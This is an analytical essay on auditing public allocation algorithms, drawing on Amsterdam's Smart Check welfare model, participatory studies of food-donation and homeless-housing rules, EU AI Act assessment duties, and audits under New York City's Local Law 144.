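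Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the council, required the city executive to weigh the council's advice expressly but allowed it to reject that advice. The executive followed the advice about variables and rejected the advice to stop the project. If the council had held a veto, the project would have ended about a year before it reached live applications.

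### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city wrote in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public register of government algorithms, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 (published accounts differ on the months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. An employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigation.

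The model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the threshold was set too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

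Chance may have contributed to the difference. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants. A 22 per cent difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 123 women and 101 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. This fits de Koning's explanation that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

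The case description on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. In it, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better evidence of how many people the model flagged, because they published their counts and the case description has none. Neither account can establish how the model compared with caseworkers because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

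In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on it, had recommended this earlier that month. The team had wanted to keep testing for perhaps another year. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Elected councillors endorsed the decision the following April. They had first heard of the pilot in the month the city planned to launch it.

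Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had asked for the project to be stopped, but Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping it was the risk of bias. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the project would probably have continued, even though the council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

Stopping the model also didn't end the unfairness, because the city went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, the council member who had co-founded the women's group, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. A veto over new tools would not have changed that system, so to improve the treatment of applicants, the council would also have needed the power to examine and challenge the caseworkers' process.

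### Testing data the journalists couldn't see

Outsiders know about these error rates because the city let journalists test its model. In early 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked the city for the model and its documentation and quickly received them. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as it knows, nobody had done this before.

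The totals showed how often the model was right and wrong for groups defined by sex, age, nationality and parenthood. The journalists had them for the training data, the 2022 trial and the live pilot, and for the model before and after the correction. This let them calculate fairness measures that the city hadn't chosen and find the bias against parents, which the city hadn't looked for.

The method depends on trusting the city, which could have returned false figures. The journalists saw no sign of this, and most of their results agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the corrected model differed from the city's published figures by more than rounding could explain.

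A council of welfare recipients could use the same arrangement. It would need someone to write the code, but its members could choose the questions and get answers without seeing their neighbours' files. They could have learned from the answers how many honest people the model would flag for each real problem it found, and then judged whether that was proportionate.

### Voting through a model of oneself

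The Pittsburgh food study went beyond consultation by having its participants' own models rank all the possible recipients of each donation. The 23 models represented donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. A computer combined their rankings using the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

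The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose the groups rank three food pantries like this:

| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B | C | A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B | A | C |
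| Donors | 11 | C | B | A |

If only first choices counted, A would win with 46 votes, against 43 for B and 11 for C. Under the Borda rule, B wins with 143 points, against 111 for A and 46 for C, because no group ranks it last. So the largest group can't always get its first choice, although it still has a lot of influence. Three staff members shared 46 votes, about 15 each, while the eight people from recipient organisations had 3 each.

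Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on five months of past donations. When the charity's dispatchers chose the recipients, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5 per cent of the donations, compared with about 20 per cent under the participants' rule. Food also went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, so the more even spread doesn't by itself show that the rule followed anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice wouldn't favour them. The simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers face.

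Participants generally said that taking part made the rule seem fairer and increased their trust in the charity. But one volunteer's trust fell when she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the combined rule fair. Such disagreement is useful in an audit, and a process designed only to win support might have hidden it.

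The participants didn't have full control. The researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews and available data. The tool showed a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Most participants liked this because a dispatcher may have information that the computer doesn't have. According to UT Austin's *Current Projects*, the researchers are exploring how to extend the method to more communities.

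### Unhoused people examine a housing tool

In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, a computer tool had been ranking people for housing for more than two years. The units that became free could house fewer than half of the county's homeless people. The tool used government records to predict whether a person who stayed homeless for the next 12 months would visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a psychiatric hospital at public expense or go to jail. It turned these predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

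Some county staff doubted that people without technical training could say anything useful about such a tool. Kuo and colleagues tested this with 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. The researchers drew eight comic strips, one for each part of the tool's design, such as its goal, its data and its use. Each strip set the scene and left a panel blank. Participants suggested what should happen there, and the researchers then showed them anonymous ideas from others and what the county had done. The sessions were private, so that homeless people didn't have to criticise the tool in front of officials.

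The participants gave specific criticisms. Several noticed that hospital stays and jail bookings cost the county money, and suspected the tool measured costs to institutions more than harm to people. One formerly homeless man thought it favoured people who cause problems for others over those who suffer quietly. Others pointed out that free clinics keep no records the county can use, and that young adults and newly homeless people may have no file. The county had an alternative questionnaire for people with little data, but one participant said he had got in because he was good at tests.

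Some objected to ranking people at all, because they considered housing a right. An examiner who checks only whether the order is correct has no way to record that objection. Moon and Guha give the objection some support by citing earlier research in which single men in North America came last for every kind of housing support. But a county with too few homes still has to choose who gets one, and a lottery is also an allocation rule. The objection is a stronger argument for building more homes than for any particular order.

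*AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), which Johnston and colleagues cite, continued this work through workshops where service providers and unhoused people discussed how communities deal with failures of such tools. Other recent studies focus on people who work in the system. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) examines how frontline workers handle conflicting reasons for collecting data while trying to get clients the services they need, and the Los Angeles study used interviews with policymakers.

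### Who is missing from the panel

All of these groups were small. If a tenth of the affected people belong to some minority, a random panel of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including none of them. Real panels aren't random. The food study recruited through the charity's email list, and all but one of its participants were white. Even a varied panel may disagree. In the housing study, a service provider thought a tool that ignored race couldn't be equitable, while an African American participant who was homeless at the time didn't think race should count.

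A small panel can still find problems. If just one member points out that a free clinic keeps no usable records, anyone can then check. Measuring how many people share an objection takes a larger sample. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. A random sample of 400 of them could have shown, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, what share agreed with the council that Smart Check was disproportionate.

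People who never reach the waiting list are harder to include. A medical worker in the housing study said officials should worry about "who's not in the waiting room". Some people distrust the county, and others are too ill to prove that they are homeless. But Kuo and colleagues recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so their study probably missed many of the same people. In the food study, the people who ate the food had no vote, although an animal shelter employee's model did. The researchers explained that these clients knew little about how donations travelled and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at recipient organisations represented their interests.

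Official records and expert committees miss the same groups, as supporters of judgement by affected people can reply, but this doesn't give a panel authority to consent on those groups' behalf. Outreach workers could look for people outside the system, and a panel could publish a list of the groups it failed to reach. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

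### Judging one's own case

A panel of claimants may also favour its own members. Patients with a rare blood type, for example, have a reason to want more points for rare blood types. If every group of patients had a veto, the ranking could never change, because moving one group up moves another down.

The food study offers some reassurance that the people affected will consider interests other than their own. Nearly all participants, including the donors themselves, gave donors the smallest or joint-smallest share of the votes. Some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short journeys, although staff had assumed that volunteers would care most about short journeys. But none of the participants would go hungry because of where a carload of food went, and people competing for a heart transplant might be less generous.

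The danger is smaller for a rule like Smart Check, because a better screening process could spare honest applicants in every group. Taxpayers and people whom early checks would save from debt also have a stake in the rule, which is an argument against giving only current recipients a vote. Where claimants do compete, a panel could vote on the general rule and leave individual cases to others. Publishing each group's votes separately would make self-interest easy to see.

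### Making advice count

Consultation can also stop as soon as a rule takes effect. In the housing county, staff and service providers used to be able to discuss the old assessment's questions every year. The new tool came with a few introductory sessions, and they heard of no follow-up. County workers found it hard to explain a person's score because the developers had discouraged questions about how the tool calculated it.

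A rule can make advice harder for officials to ignore without turning it into an absolute veto. A Dutch ordinance (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2025) requires a district's executive board to adopt advice supported by a majority of the district committee, provided the advice fits within citywide policy and the budget. The board can depart from it only in writing and for very weighty reasons. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have had to explain in 2022, before spending another year on the model, why screening every applicant was proportionate.

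Amsterdam chose a weaker arrangement for its welfare recipients. In January 2024 it abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation found the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with more staff support, including help with writing its advice. The executive appoints the members and still only has to weigh their advice. Former members of the old council can't join, which the city justifies as giving others a turn. In October 2025 the city opened the new council to people with relevant experience or expertise who are neither clients nor their representatives. It aims to keep at least six places for clients and client organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so up to half of a full council of twelve could come from outside both groups.

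## The case for independent auditors

A transplant network that audits its own rule has a reputation to protect, and patients on a panel may want a better place on the list. An auditor who neither runs the rule nor hopes to receive the good has less reason to slant the result. This matters most when the people affected can't easily complain. According to *Recital 58* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), AI systems for public benefits need special care because applicants typically depend on those benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. Someone who lives on a monthly payment may hesitate to criticise the office that sends it.

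An independent auditor can also apply the same method to many rules. Amsterdam chose for itself which kind of error to equalise between groups, and another city could choose a different kind and report equally good figures. If one auditor examined both cities with the same measures, residents could see which city investigated more applicants who were honest. And an auditor with legal powers can demand records that an agency would rather not show.

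Independent auditors know less about the subject than the authority that wrote the rule, and might not realise, for example, that a pancreas from an older donor tolerates little delay. They can hire a transplant surgeon to advise them, but the authority can't make itself independent of its own rule by hiring someone.

### Four kinds of auditor

State audit offices check how public bodies spend money and follow the law. They can usually demand files, and the agencies they examine don't choose them, but mostly they can only recommend changes. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* describes a 2025 audit of four New York State agencies, one of which serves older people. Thomas DiNapoli, the State Comptroller, said the agencies had limited training, inadequate safeguards and no inventory of their AI systems. In 2026 his office also criticised New York City for relying on its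 agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). This matters because auditors can't check a rule they don't know about, though the city answered that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

Regulators can often fine an organisation or order it to stop, and courts can strike a rule down. But regulators often wait for complaints, courts wait for lawsuits, and a rejected applicant may not know that a computer ranked them. Regulators and courts also judge whether a rule is lawful, and many different sets of weights may be lawful.

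Professional auditors have technical skills and can examine many similar systems in a year. But the organisation they audit usually chooses and pays them, so a strict auditor may lose business. This is a conflict of interest even if the auditor has no stake in who gets the good being allocated.

Researchers and journalists choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they can't force anyone to cooperate. Journalists were able to test Amsterdam's model only because the city agreed to run their code. An agency with something to hide can refuse, so voluntary audits will tend to cover the more open agencies.

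### What each check needs

Auditors with black-box access can submit invented applicants and see how the rule ranks them. White-box access also lets them read the code and weights. They may also need material from outside the program, such as answers from an elicitation study, or decision logs, which record who applied, what the agency knew about them and what it decided.

| Check | People's answers | Score's code | Decision logs | Estimates of benefit |
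|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the value function predict people's answers? | Needed | Value function only | – | – |
| Does the rule pursue that value function? | – | Needed | Needed for simulation | Needed |
| Do staff follow the rule? | – | Needed | Needed | – |
| Do groups receive the good at equal rates? | – | – | Needed | – |
| Which values do the decisions imply? | – | Helps | Needed | Needed |
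| Do those values match the stated ones? | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed |

An auditor can compare groups using only the logs, as long as they record who belongs to which group. That may be one reason lawmakers ask for this check more often than the others. For the check on people's answers, an auditor should also ask new people new questions, because the operator chose the original participants.

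An auditor can't infer a rule's implied values from its logs alone because, as with PROGRESA's ranking, a household can rank high either because it gains more or because its gain is given more weight. More entries wouldn't help, since each new household adds another unknown gain. For any positive weights the auditor proposes, some set of gains would produce the same ranking.

Reading the code helps only partly. If it adds five points for a disability, the designers may have expected disabled applicants to gain more, or they may have decided that the same gain should count for more. Some rules calculate the gain separately, as the UK liver score does by subtracting one survival forecast from another. An auditor can then read the weights from the formula, but must still check the forecasts, because an error in them can have the same effect as a hidden weight. The liver score's five-year limit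 reduced the calculated gains of younger patients, much as a lower weight would have.

Legal powers don't solve this problem either, because an audit office can demand every file an agency has but not the results of a trial nobody ran. A housing agency could produce some evidence by drawing lots among applicants with nearly equal scores and later comparing those who got a flat with those who didn't. This would measure the gains from getting a flat only for applicants near the cut-off.

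### What European law requires

The AI Act imposes its main safeguards on systems it calls high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples, such as ranking applications for social housing, dividing limited hours of home care and flagging benefit applications for investigation, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. The examples don't mention organs, but the category includes healthcare services, in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and ranking patients for scarce organs resembles ranking people for scarce care. The Act doesn't cover the American, British and Mexican rules discussed so far.

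Before a public body first uses a high-risk system of this kind, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page requires it to describe:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what harm they might suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

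The body carries out this assessment itself and sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Developers of such systems also do their own check, following a procedure that doesn't involve an outside certifier, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. So although the Act treats a housing or welfare rule as high-risk, it doesn't require an independent audit before the rule takes effect.

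Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can provide independent scrutiny later by asking to see the documents that the Act requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sends these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the developer or the user where necessary. The rights bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws.

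The same amendments delayed the duties, including those for benefits and services, which now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In December 2026, the Act therefore doesn't yet oblige any public body to carry out the rights assessment. The Act generally applies to systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts ranking applicants in December 2026 and doesn't change its system's design therefore has more than three and a half years to comply. It is also unclear how an assessment due before first use would apply to a system that has been running for years.

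Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. One standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Another change lets agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. If an agency relies on this provision, an outside auditor would have to write tests for the agency's staff to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

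### Whether any of this tests values

None of the six parts of the assessment covers what the affected people think should count. A housing agency could list single adults as an affected group, describe the harm of a long wait and set up a complaints desk without asking anybody whether families should come first. This omission reflects lawmakers' decision, discussed by Mantelero (2025), to depart from an approach centred on whether AI fits the values of the communities that will live with it.

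Consultation is optional under *Recital 96* (European Commission), which says public bodies "could" involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants meaningful engagement to be compulsory. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the assessment. Either change would let people raise harms that officials had missed. But a meeting about risks doesn't establish how much weight those people would give to waiting time, so an auditor would still have nothing to compare the rule with.

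ENNHRI also wants assessors to measure systems against human rights standards, which differ from people's values. Most residents might support a housing rule that violates a minority's rights, and many rules that respect everybody's rights will still conflict with what most people want. Human rights law goes further than a bias test in one respect, since judges can ask whether an intrusion into private life is proportionate. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check partly on that ground.

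The Act's quality criteria for training data come closest to a check on values. If designers learned a value function from people's answers, those answers are training data, and a regulator could ask whether the right people gave them. That would be a good question for a heart allocation rule based on the answers of 26 academics. But even with a perfect sample, the finished rule could ignore what people said, and none of the duties described here requires anyone to compare the rule with their answers.

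### Mandatory audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires outside audits of certain automated tools used for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an outside auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. Like rules for allocating kidneys, these tools help decide who gets something scarce.

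The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the highest share of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

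Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues searched systematically for a 2024 study and found 13 different reports and 13 notices, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that the final law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say theirs don't. Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 reports, 96 per cent were above 0.8. This may be weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

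Gerchick and colleagues carried out a larger search, in which six researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months and collected 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for roughly 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated tools. Of the audits the researchers collected, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8.

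Many of the published figures are also a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real use, and in some of those the scores came from a random number generator. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

Missing data are an even bigger problem, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them instead, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.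 They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group, but when they assumed the same mix as among the other applicants, 28 per cent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8, which is high for audits that are supposed to detect bias.

Three firms wrote more than half of the audit reports. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Job applicants can learn very little from a pass, because the auditor may have been lenient or employers may not have published the failures.

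The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, didn't correct these problems. A State Comptroller review published in December 2025 concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one possible breach, and that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that it had missed.

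According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. As a result, applicants often don't know that a computer has screened them. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of a firm that performs these audits.

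This is good evidence for having a state audit office check the regulator, but it does little to support leaving the work to auditors whom employers choose. It also shows how narrow a mandatory audit can be. If a hiring tool ranked applicants by how long they had been out of work, the audit would cover only whether selection rates differed by sex and race, not whether anyone thinks unemployment should count against an applicant.

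### Who chooses the standard

Being able to test an allocation rule does not give an auditor the right to decide what the rule should value. If an audit office declared that distance counted for too much in lung allocation, it would be choosing between patients, which nobody had asked it to do. If it tested only what the law specifies, it would probably end up checking for discrimination and reviewing paperwork. A certificate could then do harm, because people may read "passed an independent audit" as a judgement that the rule is fair.

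Supporters of independent audit can reply that the work could be split, as it is for company accounts, where one body writes the accounting standards and other people check the books. A legislature, a public body or a panel that includes affected people would set the standard for an allocation rule, and the auditor would test the rule against it. The auditor could then do the technical work, such as reading code, and leave judgments such as what a year of life is worth to whoever set the standard.

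Independent auditing is a good answer only if the standard is very precise. Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors disagree over a simple division, they will disagree far more over a standard such as "reasonable priority for people who have waited longest".

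Even a numerical standard can leave important choices open. Suppose a panel requires the weight on years of life, relative to waiting time, to be between 0.45 and 0.55. Rules with weights of 0.46 and 0.54 both pass, but they give the organ to different people in the earlier example of two candidates. The auditor shouldn't choose between these rules, but can show the panel which kinds of patients change places in the ranking as the weight varies within the range. The panel can then narrow the range or decide that either order is acceptable.

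The panel also has to decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose it wants a rule to agree with its own judgement on 90 per cent of difficult pairs, and the auditor tests 100 of them. A rule that agrees on only 85 per cent of such pairs overall will still match the panel on 90 or more of the 100 about one time in ten. A higher pass mark would catch more of these rules, but it would also reject more good ones. The auditor can calculate both risks, but the panel should decide which mistake is worse, because that depends on how each would affect patients.

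Setting and testing the standard will take several rounds, so a panel may see results before it settles the standard and then relax it to fit an existing rule. The panel should publish the standard before the test and explain any later change. A public body other than the agency being audited should choose and pay the auditor, and the agency should be required to respond to the findings by a fixed date.

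Splitting the work doesn't settle who should sit on the panel, and a badly chosen panel would give even a careful auditor a bad standard to apply. But European countries may be able to try this arrangement without a new EU law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the Act's rights assessment is a minimum and that national authorities may demand more. On that reading, a government could require a housing agency to have a panel set the priorities and an outside auditor test the ranking against them before the agency assigns any flats.
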